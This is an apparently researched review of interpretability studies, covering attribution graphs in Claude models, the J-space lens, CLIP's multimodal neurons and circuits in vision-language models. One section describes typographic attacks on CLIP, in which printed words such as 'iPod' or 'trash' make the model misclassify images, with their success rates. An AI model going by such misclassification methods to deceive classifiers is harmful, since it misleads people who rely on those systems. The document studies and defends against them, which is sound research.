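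Lindsey's own work has the same problem. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, features for antonyms seem to act by changing where attention heads attend, so the graph cannot show one of the main steps. Ameisen and colleagues suggested attributing attention to pairs of features, one at each end of the connection, but the number of pairs grows very quickly. In March 2025 they considered this one of the most important open problems.

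Error terms can also hide a computation. When a request for malware contained words with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on those words were errors, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can matter. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer, and Haiku may make up an answer when those features are wrongly suppressed. Finally, features can be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

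### Open models and tools

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku, so replication depends on open models. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step circuitry for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This suggests that the Dallas result is not peculiar to one company's model, but it concerns the same well-studied question and does not show how often the method would succeed on others. Those findings also relied on people interpreting the graphs by hand. *ADAG* automatically groups and describes components, which should let researchers study many more prompts, although they still need interventions to confirm the descriptions.

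*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that builds attribution graphs. Users can also test a graph by setting a feature to any value and observing the output. Two of the paper's four authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, worked on the original papers. The library needs a trained transcoder, and training one can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

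### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied unspoken intermediate steps with a different method. Instead of tracing one prompt in detail, their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of (change in the final activation / small change in this layer's activation)

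The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights that turn final activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. Each word also has its own direction at each layer. Unlike the frozen attribution graphs, the calculation by default includes effects that pass through changes in attention, but it does not identify which heads are responsible.

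Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test the role of "spider", the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, coordinates of 4 and 1 would become 1 and 4. The model then answered "6".

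Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5. This is a much more systematic test than a single swap of Texas for California. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers, which is evidence that the animal is a real intermediate step.

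They next asked whether these word directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a small number of word directions, usually no more than 25, can reconstruct. For 90 questions, they built a probe for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the probe into its J-space part and the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
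|---|---|
| The directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance but most of its effect. Even the 28% seems to depend on later layers copying the concept back into the J-space, since the effect almost disappeared when the researchers blocked this copying.

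### How much the workspace claim rests on

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace. In that neuroscience theory, a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once, while most processing stays local and unconscious. If the comparison holds, only some tasks should depend on the J-space. After a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer about the language and its choice of a famous author in that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

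Larger ablations gave a similar pattern. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because the text then contained the intermediate results.

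These experiments are good evidence that the J-space has a special role in some kinds of reasoning, but calling it a "workspace" is a stronger claim. The lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words, so it is not surprising that the model can report what they contain. The division between flexible and automatic tasks is also partly circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't rely on the J-space, but then no experiment could find an automatic task that does. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

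The claim that many processes share its contents has mixed support. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, so the lens may be missing the direction the model uses. The paper also reports that word directions connect to the model's weights more broadly than other directions. These connections need testing with interventions, because Ameisen and colleagues found that many strongly connected pairs of transcoder features are never active together.

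Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. They found no clearly separate processors, and information passes through the layers once for each token instead of circulating as it does in the brain. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and the researchers could not interpret some of its word lists. They take no position on subjective experience.

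Anthropic invited comments from neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the report was still changing during their discussions, partly in response to their questions. Independent replication has only started. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which tests the lens but not the workspace claim.

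### Dating the case

Lindsey and colleagues published their observation of the Texas features, their interventions on them and the component-level account together on 27 March 2025, so both lags are zero. If we count from the Claude 3 Sonnet features of May 2024 instead, the lag from observation to intervention is still zero, but the lag to the component-level account is ten months and spans two different models. The component-level account doesn't explain attention, so anyone who requires that would consider it unfinished.

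Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the observation of the J-space and the interventions together on 6 July 2026, so the first lag, from observation to intervention, is again zero. The paper's evidence from weights begins to explain the components, but there is no full account yet.

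## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both on text about the bridge and on pictures of it. Three years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had found single neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, that responded both to pictures of a subject and to images of its written name. This became the best-known finding about the inside of a multimodal network, but researchers know much less about how these neurons work than about how the name mover heads in GPT-2 do.

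### How CLIP matches images with captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how they trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. The model scores a picture and a caption by cosine similarity:

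similarity = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

Each training step used 32,768 images with their captions, which gives about 1.07 billion possible pairings. Training raised the similarity between image and caption in the 32,768 real pairs and lowered it in all the others. The model had to identify which caption belonged to which image, but didn't have to predict the caption's words.

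This lets CLIP classify images without further training. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the caption most similar to the image. Before converting similarities into probabilities, it multiplies them by a learned factor of at most 100. At 100, a similarity of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" makes "dog" about 148 times as likely (e^5 ≈ 148), so a small change in the image vector can reverse the answer.

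OpenAI trained five versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder (a ResNet) and three with a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and processes them like tokens. The well-known multimodal neurons come from a ResNet. Most of the later work on CLIP's components uses vision transformers, so it does not concern the same neurons.

### A neuron for Spider-Man

In 2005, neuroscientists reported human neurons that responded to a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of the person's name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and an image of the word "spider". The word is part of the image, so CLIP's text encoder is not involved.

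Two of the researchers found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that activated each neuron most strongly. The team then also used feature visualisation and tested the neurons on English words drawn as images. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%.

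"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a neuron for Donald Trump more closely by sorting about 650 images from across the neuron's range of activation into categories. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It also responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence, so the paper compares neurons of this kind to topics rather than to detectors for one object.

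Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. When OpenAI announced the work, it noted that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team had found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction or some more complex structure in the model's activations. Even a carefully labelled catalogue of neurons would miss such a concept.

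*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) later reported multimodal neurons for colours in earlier layers, again by looking at which neurons were active. All of this evidence is observational. Goh and colleagues also fitted a classifier that used an average of three neurons per ImageNet category, and the correct category was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of images. That is a high score for so few neurons, but the classifier is a probe and does not test which neurons CLIP itself uses.

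*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* does contain one intervention on single neurons, in a footnote. The researchers wanted to know which neurons contribute to the score for an emotion word, and approximated the score as

score ≈ xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

Here x lists the activations in the last convolutional layer, t is the text vector, and W summarises the weights between them. For a given caption, Wt assigns each neuron a weight. The largest weights for "I feel bored" belonged to neurons for "relaxed" and "grumpy". To check the approximation, the researchers gave CLIP a blank image and, for each of their published examples, artificially raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight. The score for the matching emotion word rose each time.

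This steering effect is fairly predictable, because the researchers had chosen each neuron for its large weight to that word. It confirms that the approximation gets the direction right. Testing whether the neuron is necessary would mean removing it while CLIP processes a photograph of a bored face and measuring how far the score for "bored" falls.

### The typographic attack

Because one CLIP neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog might make CLIP mistake it for a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. They tested it by putting handwritten labels on household objects, and CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

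To measure how often the attack works, they printed a word at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if the model then rated the target category most likely, and they did not count photographs the model had already put in that category. Before the attack, the model classified 74.2% of images correctly.

| Text added | Target category | How the researchers chose the text | Success |
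|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | From a neuron's responses | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | By searching category names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | From a neuron's responses | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | From a neuron's responses | 36.4% |

The added text changed only 7–8% of the pixels. The "meow" attack is the most interesting because the word does not name any category. Looking at neurons therefore produced useful predictions about the whole model, though someone could have thought of writing "meow" on a photograph without studying neurons.

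In the attack on the dog, the researchers changed the picture and did not intervene on the finance neuron directly, although OpenAI describes the attack as "forcing the finance neuron to fire". Dollar signs in a picture can change thousands of activations at once, including those of any other neuron that responds to writing. Suppose they raise the score for "piggy bank" by 8, with 2 of that coming through the finance neuron and 6 through other neurons. If "piggy bank" needs a rise of 5 to win, the attack would succeed even without the finance neuron. If instead 6 came through the finance neuron and 2 through the others, the attack would fail without it. The picture and the answer are the same in both cases, so the attack's success doesn't show whether the finance neuron was necessary.

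In the terms Vig and colleagues used for GPT-2, the attack measures a total effect, while a claim about the neuron requires measuring an indirect effect. The missing experiment is to leave the dollar signs in the picture while holding the finance neuron at its value for the unmarked dog. If CLIP still answered "piggy bank", the neuron would not be necessary for the attack.

The attack does show that writing in an image strongly influences CLIP's answer. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) made this comparison more exact with the SCAM benchmark, which contains photographs of real labels, the same scenes with the text removed, and versions with text added digitally. They found that misleading text significantly shifts predictions across many models. But a wrong answer does not prove that the apple has disappeared from CLIP's representation. The model had to pick one category, and a caption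 that mentioned both the apple and its label might have scored higher than a caption that mentioned only one.

### Describing attention heads in words

The vision-transformer versions of CLIP make it easier to trace contributions to the answer. Besides the image patches, the encoder processes an extra token called the class token, and its final value becomes the image vector. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the residual stream to write the image vector as a sum:

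image vector = initial term + contributions of the MLPs + Σ c(i, ℓ, h)

Here c(i, ℓ, h) is what attention head h in layer ℓ adds from patch i. Each contribution lies in the same space as the caption vectors, so the researchers could compare it with text directly. For one head that deals with places, the description "Photo taken in Paris, France" matched an image strongly because of the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

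Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12% in the ViT-L version of CLIP, and by 1.7 and 3.2 points in two other versions. The MLPs may still matter a great deal, because this ablation doesn't change what they pass on to later attention layers. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect.

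The TextSpan algorithm then described each head in the last four layers. From a pool of 3,498 sentences, mostly written by ChatGPT, it selects the one that accounts for the most variation in a head's output, removes that variation, and repeats. For one head it chose "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads specialised in colours, textures or the number of objects, although some had no clear role. When the researchers kept only 60 text directions per head and replaced the rest of its output with the average, ViT-L still reached 72.77% accuracy. Random directions did worse however many they used, so the wording of the descriptions matters.

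Gandelsman and colleagues used ablation to test some of the labels they had given to heads. The Waterbirds dataset places land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, and models often misclassify a waterbird on land. They replaced the direct contributions of the heads labelled as location heads with their averages, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst.

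| Model | No ablation | Best of five random sets of ten heads | Location heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

This comes close to a necessity test. For ViT-L, many of the errors depended on the location heads, as expected from their labels. But removing random heads also helped, so only about 15 points of the 25-point gain came from choosing the location heads. The gain for the largest model, ViT-H, was only six points.

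### What neurons pass on to later heads

The small direct effect of the MLPs left their neurons unexplained. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore followed what each neuron contributes to the image vector through later attention heads. They call this its second-order effect. For one patch and one head, it is

(neuron's activation × head's attention to the patch) × a fixed direction

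If the activation is 2 and the attention is 0.3, the head adds 0.6 times the fixed direction to the image vector. Summing over all patches and later heads gives the full second-order effect.

Gandelsman and colleagues compared two ways of ablating every neuron in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model. When they set the neurons to their average activations and let the rest of the network respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged only the second-order effects and held everything else at its original value, accuracy was 29.6%. Removing only the second-order pathway did more harm than removing the neurons' whole contribution, which they attribute to self-repair, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2. The 29.6% figure is a better guide to how much the pathway normally contributes, while the 52.3% figure reflects what CLIP actually loses when the neurons stop varying.

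Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and approximating that effect with a single direction reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers also described these directions in text. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as yachts and convertible cars. These neurons look harder to interpret than those in the earlier study, which classed 76% as interpretable, but the two studies examined different architectures and layers. The earlier study also judged neurons mainly by the images and words that activate them, while the later one judged them by what they add to the output.

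Gandelsman and colleagues used the mixed concepts to design misleading pictures. To make CLIP classify a dog as a deer, they looked for things that its neurons associated with deer and had an image generator add them to pictures of dogs. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 of 100 such pictures, compared with 0.3 when the researchers chose neurons at random. For four other pairs of categories, the attack succeeded with between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures per 100. This result is more informative than the typographic attack because the random-neuron comparison ties success to particular neurons. But the researchers changed only the pictures, so the result supports their descriptions of the neurons without showing that the pictures caused the errors through those neurons.

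Like the attribution graphs for Haiku, the method leaves out how neurons change where later heads attend. It follows a neuron's output but does not examine what makes the neuron active or how neurons affect one another.

### Heads that transmit written words

*Dyslexify*, which first appeared in August 2025 as *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, looks for the components of CLIP that make the typographic attack work. The test images were photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, each with the name of a random wrong category written on it. In the second half of CLIP's vision transformers, the paper identifies attention heads that extract information about written words and carry it to the class token. Ablating a selected group of these heads raised performance on images with misleading text by up to 22.06%, without retraining.

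This necessity test addresses the question left open by the apple example. Much of the attack's effect depends on a group of heads that transmit writing, whatever it says. Concept neurons may still play a part, since they might respond to the word before or after these heads move it. But the test shows that much of the attack can be explained without a neuron for finance or Spider-Man.

### Sparse autoencoders on image encoders

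Researchers have also trained SAEs on CLIP, partly in the hope of separating concepts that share a neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score for how far a unit responds to a single concept. Sparser and larger dictionaries scored higher, and a large study with human raters supported the score. These results concern labels, but the paper also reports steering effects in models that generate text about images. Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied how steerable CLIP is under typographic attacks, and their evidence is also mainly of a steering effect. Prisma, an open-source library for interpretability research on vision models, makes such experiments easier to run.

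Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used steering to improve classification. Their method, visual sparse steering, finds the SAE features that are most active for an image, strengthens them all by the same factor, and adds the resulting change to CLIP's activation x. They show that this is equivalent to

new activation = x + α(x − b) + αε

followed by rescaling to the original length. Here b is approximately the average activation, α sets the strength, and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. If x is (3, 4), b is (1, 2), α is 0.5 and the reconstruction is perfect, the result before rescaling is (4, 5).

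The method raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, from 63.96% to 68.08%, its largest gain without labels. But with a perfect reconstruction, ε is zero and the features disappear from the formula. The improvement comes from moving an image away from the average image, and a different dictionary with the same b would do equally well. This steering effect therefore provides little evidence about whether any individual feature means what its label suggests.

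Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried strengthening only the useful features, which they identified by retrieving similar images and using their true labels to see which features went with the right category. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 85.40%. They conclude that the features that matter for reconstructing an activation need not be the ones that matter for the task.

The conclusion is plausible, but the 17-point difference is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The CLIP Steering baseline, which had the same labels, reached 84.12% and beat the SAE version on another dataset, so most of the gain seems to come from the labels. Replacing CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions gives better evidence of the gap. On Tiny-ImageNet, this lowered accuracy from 56.64% to 39.49% in the best of three versions, so dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations had lost much of what distinguishes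 the categories.

### Describing a feature from a blank image

A vision-language model that generates text can describe features in its own image encoder. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave such a model a plain white image, added one SAE feature to the activations at every position in the image encoder, and asked the language model what it saw. They used Gemma 3 and InternVL3, whose encoders are related to CLIP but are not OpenAI's original.

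Features are usually labeled from the images that activate them most strongly, but these labels can mislead when two things often appear together. For one feature, the top images produced the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When the feature was steered with a blank image, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries and mentioned no bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. With one way of highlighting the top images, 125 features that had been described as background under steering received a label about an animal. Because the 300 features were chosen for disagreement, this figure does not estimate how common the problem is.

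To test the labels, the researchers generated new images from each label and checked whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 3, labels from steering alone scored 0.675, compared with 0.723 to 0.791 for labels from top images. Combining the two methods scored 0.788 to 0.838. Steering with random directions instead of features scored much lower, so the labels depend on the feature.

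A label based on steering alone describes only what steering the feature does. Its lower score is consistent with Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's evidence that a feature's effects can differ from what activates it. A necessity test would remove the branch feature while the model processed an image of a real branch.

### Dating the case

Goh and colleagues published the observation on 4 March 2021. A footnote in the same article describes raising neurons' activations on a blank image, so the first lag, from observation to intervention, is zero. If the intervention must be an ablation on real photographs, it dates to June 2024, 39 months later, though Gandelsman and colleagues ablated whole layers of neurons in a different type of encoder.

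The second lag has not ended. The June 2024 work traces where the output of CLIP's neurons goes, and *Dyslexify* identifies heads that carry information about written words. But as of late 2026, more than five and a half years after the discovery of the Spider-Man neuron, no published circuit appears to explain how earlier layers combine a mask, a spider and the letters of the word "spider" to activate it.

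## Visual question answering in vision-language models

In visual question answering, a vision-language model receives a picture and a question, such as "What colour is the car?", and writes a short answer. CLIP can match a photograph with a caption but cannot write answers, so developers build these models by connecting an image encoder, often one from CLIP, to a language model.

Researchers first located the layers and tokens that matter for the answer, then later looked for circuits. Some circuit studies measure how much of the model's behaviour a set of components accounts for, and others explain what individual features seem to do, but no study described here does both.

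### How a picture becomes tokens

Most current vision-language models process a picture in three steps:

1. An image encoder divides the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each, using attention to combine information from different patches.
2. An adapter converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for its token embeddings.
3. The language model takes the resulting image tokens together with the tokens of the question, and predicts the answer one token at a time.

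*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, turns a picture into tokens. The model resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It then pools these into 256 image tokens, one for every 16 patches. A short question may add only ten or twenty more tokens.

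In many vision-language models, the image tokens come before the question tokens, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. The question tokens can therefore take information from the image tokens, but the language model processes the image tokens the same way whatever the question is.

### Why text methods do not carry over directly

Changing one name was enough to reverse the right answer in the IOI task, but a picture has no obvious equivalent. If the question is which animal is on the sofa, replacing a dog with a cat changes every patch the animal covers, and probably its shadow too. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, even the tokens for an unchanged wall may differ. If restoring one component brings back the answer "dog", that component may carry the species, the colour of the fur or just the outline.

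The number of tokens makes this worse. Information about the dog may be spread over dozens of image tokens, so restoring any one of them may do little even if the group is essential. Restoring a large group has a stronger effect but locates the information less precisely.

Features on image tokens are also hard to label. A person can read the word that a text feature is active on, but an image token may combine information from several parts of the picture, so its position does not reliably show what the feature responds to. Yang and colleagues made heat maps of the regions the encoder had attended to, but the maps sometimes highlighted nothing relevant. They also had no reliable way to label the features they expected in the lowest layers, such as patterns and colours.

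Labelling features also takes a lot of computation. A paragraph of a few hundred words can supply hundreds of useful examples of what activates a feature, but Yang and colleagues estimate that in unfavourable cases all 256 tokens of an image are no more informative than a single text token. Collecting activations for the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took them 20 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with 20 minutes to compute the graph itself.

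In February 2025, Lin, Basu and colleagues concluded in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that text methods can work on multimodal models with moderate changes, but that describing image embeddings in human terms needs new methods. They found that researchers had made only limited use of causal tracing on multimodal models, and they called extracting circuits for particular tasks "still an open problem".

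### From noise to matched pictures

The earliest interventions adapted causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to locate facts in GPT-2. In 2023, Palit and colleagues introduced a causal tracing tool for BLIP, a model that generates text about images. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe it as one of the few early efforts of this kind. BLIP has an older design in which the text layers get image information through separate cross-attention layers, so a result about its layers does not directly apply to a model that places image tokens among the text tokens.

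*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Basu and colleagues, June 2024) extended causal tracing to visual question answering. Lin and colleagues credit this study, Palit's, and one by Yu and Ananiadou with identifying layers that guide the answer. This is evidence of where important information passes, but it does not show which components compute the answer or in what order.

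The same month, Golovanevsky and colleagues proposed NOTICE, which replaces noise with semantically matched images. For a question about a car's colour, a matched pair might show the same street, once with a red car and once with a blue one. Patching between the two would tend to identify components that carry the colour, whereas noise could also remove the car and the rest of the scene.

Using matched pictures narrows the difference between two runs but rarely reduces it to one variable. A generated picture of the blue car may also differ in its reflections or in the angle of a wheel. Someone has to check that the pairs match, which isn't necessary when swapping "John" for "Mary" in text.

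### Blocking attention between picture and question

In a study that appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and at a conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops one group of tokens from attending to another. Geva and colleagues had developed the method to study factual recall. It leaves the input unchanged, so researchers don't have to corrupt a picture or find a matching one.

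They tested four models from the LLaVA family, which combines CLIP's encoder with various language models. The questions came from six groups in a dataset called GQA, and they kept only those that the model under study answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability:

change = (probability after − probability before) / probability before

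A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is therefore a change of −60%.

In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13b, blocking the last token's attention to the picture had little effect on the answer's probability for most kinds of question. Blocking its attention to the question lowered that probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the picture had the largest effect, lowering the probability by an average of about 60% when applied in roughly the first five layers. For four of the six kinds of question, there was a second drop of about 21% when this attention was blocked around the tenth layer.

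The image therefore seems to influence the answer mainly through the question tokens. Visual information moves into these tokens first, and then from them to the last token in the middle layers.

To find out what information moves at each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches containing the objects in the question from the rest of the picture. Blocking the rest caused most of the damage in the earliest layers, while blocking the relevant objects mattered more around the tenth layer. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the scene to the question, then details of the relevant objects.

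The order of these two stages is well supported, since the models gave similar results, but there is less support for calling the first stage "general". The rest of the picture often covers many more tokens than one object does, so blocking it could have a greater effect partly because more connections are cut. Blocking equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant tokens would help to separate these explanations.

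The researchers also converted the last token's activation into word probabilities at every layer. The right answer appeared in lower case in the middle layers, with a probability of about 20% to 70%, and the capitalised form replaced it in later layers. This evidence is observational, but it fits the timing of the knockout results. Neither experiment identifies the heads and neurons that recognise the object or choose the word.

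### The same task in words and pictures

Four months after the survey called multimodal circuits an open problem, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reported circuits for five tasks. The study examined why vision-language models often do worse with a picture than with equivalent text. Gemma-3-12B, for example, counted correctly in 89.3% of word lists but only 73.4% of pictures.

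Each task had a version in words and a version in pictures:

- counting objects of one kind
- solving an arithmetic problem
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a row
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

In the picture version of the arithmetic task, the sum appeared in black type on a white background. For factual recall, the researchers removed pictures that gave away the answer, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

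They divided every prompt into the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. A component was an attention head or an MLP neuron at one position. To rank the components, they used gradients, as Marks and colleagues had done for agreement, to estimate how much the answer would change if each component took its value from another prompt with a different answer.

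For each task and model, Nikankin and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. They measured faithfulness on prompts they had not used to find the circuit, and replaced everything outside the circuit with values from another prompt. They found such circuits in Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Text circuits needed an average of 7% of the model's components and picture circuits needed 15%, a difference they attribute to the larger number of image tokens.

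This is a much stronger test than locating an important layer, but the circuits are large. Fifteen per cent of the components in a model with billions of parameters is far too many for a person to inspect, and the researchers did not label them individually. They also chose the other prompt at random from the same task. Two pictures with different answers may differ in many other ways, so the circuit can include components that carry only those other differences.

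### How much do the circuits overlap?

To compare the circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components in both by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 components that share 30 have an overlap of 30/170, or about 0.18. They then corrected for the overlap expected between random circuits of the same sizes:

corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

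Across the tasks and models, the overlap between the text and picture circuits averaged about 18%. An overlap of 18% can mean that two circuits of equal size have nearly a third of their components in common. If the measured overlap is 0.22 and random circuits overlap by 0.05, the corrected value is also about 0.18 (0.17/0.95).

They next swapped parts between the two circuits, one at a time, to test whether the circuits perform the same function. For example, they kept the text circuit but replaced its components at the question tokens with those from the picture circuit. They then compared the faithfulness of this hybrid with that of the intact circuit and of a version with random components at the same tokens.

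| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Result of swapping the components |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or equivalent text | Close to 0 | No better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Little loss of faithfulness |
| Last token | 38% | Little loss of faithfulness |

The swaps are more informative than the overlap alone because they show that largely different components can do the same job at the question tokens. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the two versions differ mainly in how the model processes the picture or its text equivalent, before combining that information with the question.

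The result also makes it harder to call either circuit *the* circuit for the task. If two mostly separate sets of components at the question tokens work equally well, the selection method has chosen one of several possible sets. Two circuits found from different prompts for the same text task might not overlap completely either, and their overlap would be a better upper limit than a perfect score of 1. Differences in size also lower the overlap score, since a circuit of 7 components that lies entirely within one of 15 scores only 7/15, or 0.47.

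### Moving late activations to earlier layers

As image tokens pass through the language model, their activations become more similar to those of the equivalent text. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this happens too late, after information from the image has moved to the question tokens. Zhang's results in LLaVA fit this hypothesis, because most of that transfer occurred in the first third of the layers.

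They tested it with back-patching. They ran the model once and saved the image tokens' activations from a later layer, then ran it again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer, so that the question tokens could attend to the more text-like version. This raised accuracy on the picture tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gains varied widely, with Pixtral improving by 17.8 points on sentiment and Qwen by only 0.3 points on factual recall.

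Back-patching also helped on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. On 3,000 questions, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma. The method requires no training but needs a partial second run of the model. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best for each model and task, so the gains might be smaller on new questions with the layers fixed in advance.

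A second run gives the model extra computation, which could help by itself. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text versions, and the gains were smaller than for images in roughly 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but accuracy on some text tasks was already close to 100%, so it could hardly improve. Qwen, for example, solved 99.2% of the text arithmetic problems and 67.6% of those in pictures. The text control is therefore more convincing for tasks where the model still made many errors on text. Repeating the back-patching usually reduced accuracy, which is at least evidence against the idea that more processing always helps.

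### Attribution graphs for Gemma

The circuits in Nikankin's study consist of unlabeled heads and neurons. To describe the steps in terms of features, Yang and colleagues in February 2026 adapted the attribution-graph method that Anthropic had used on Claude. They trained a transcoder for each of Gemma-3-4B's 34 language-model layers, using text, captioned pictures and questions about pictures. For each graph, people examined the features, grouped those that seemed to have similar functions, and drew a simplified circuit.

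These were separate transcoders for each layer, without the cross-layer connections that Ameisen and colleagues used to shorten their graphs. Yang and colleagues often saw many nearly identical visual features in one graph. They suspect that this problem is worse than in text models because image tokens are dense with information.

The graphs suggest that visual and verbal information stay partly separate for much of the model. Features that represented both how something looks and its name appeared only from about layer 20. A picture of a sea otter also activated a feature for sea lions, probably because the animals look alike, and a picture of Mars with no space shuttles in it activated features for them. These findings provide useful hypotheses about how Gemma connects ideas, but on their own they describe only activations and estimated effects in a modified model.

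In the clearest intervention, Yang and colleagues gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars and then with a picture of Earth, and traced a circuit for each. In the Mars run, they then suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance and activated the Earth features from the other circuit. Later features and the final output changed to ones related to Earth.

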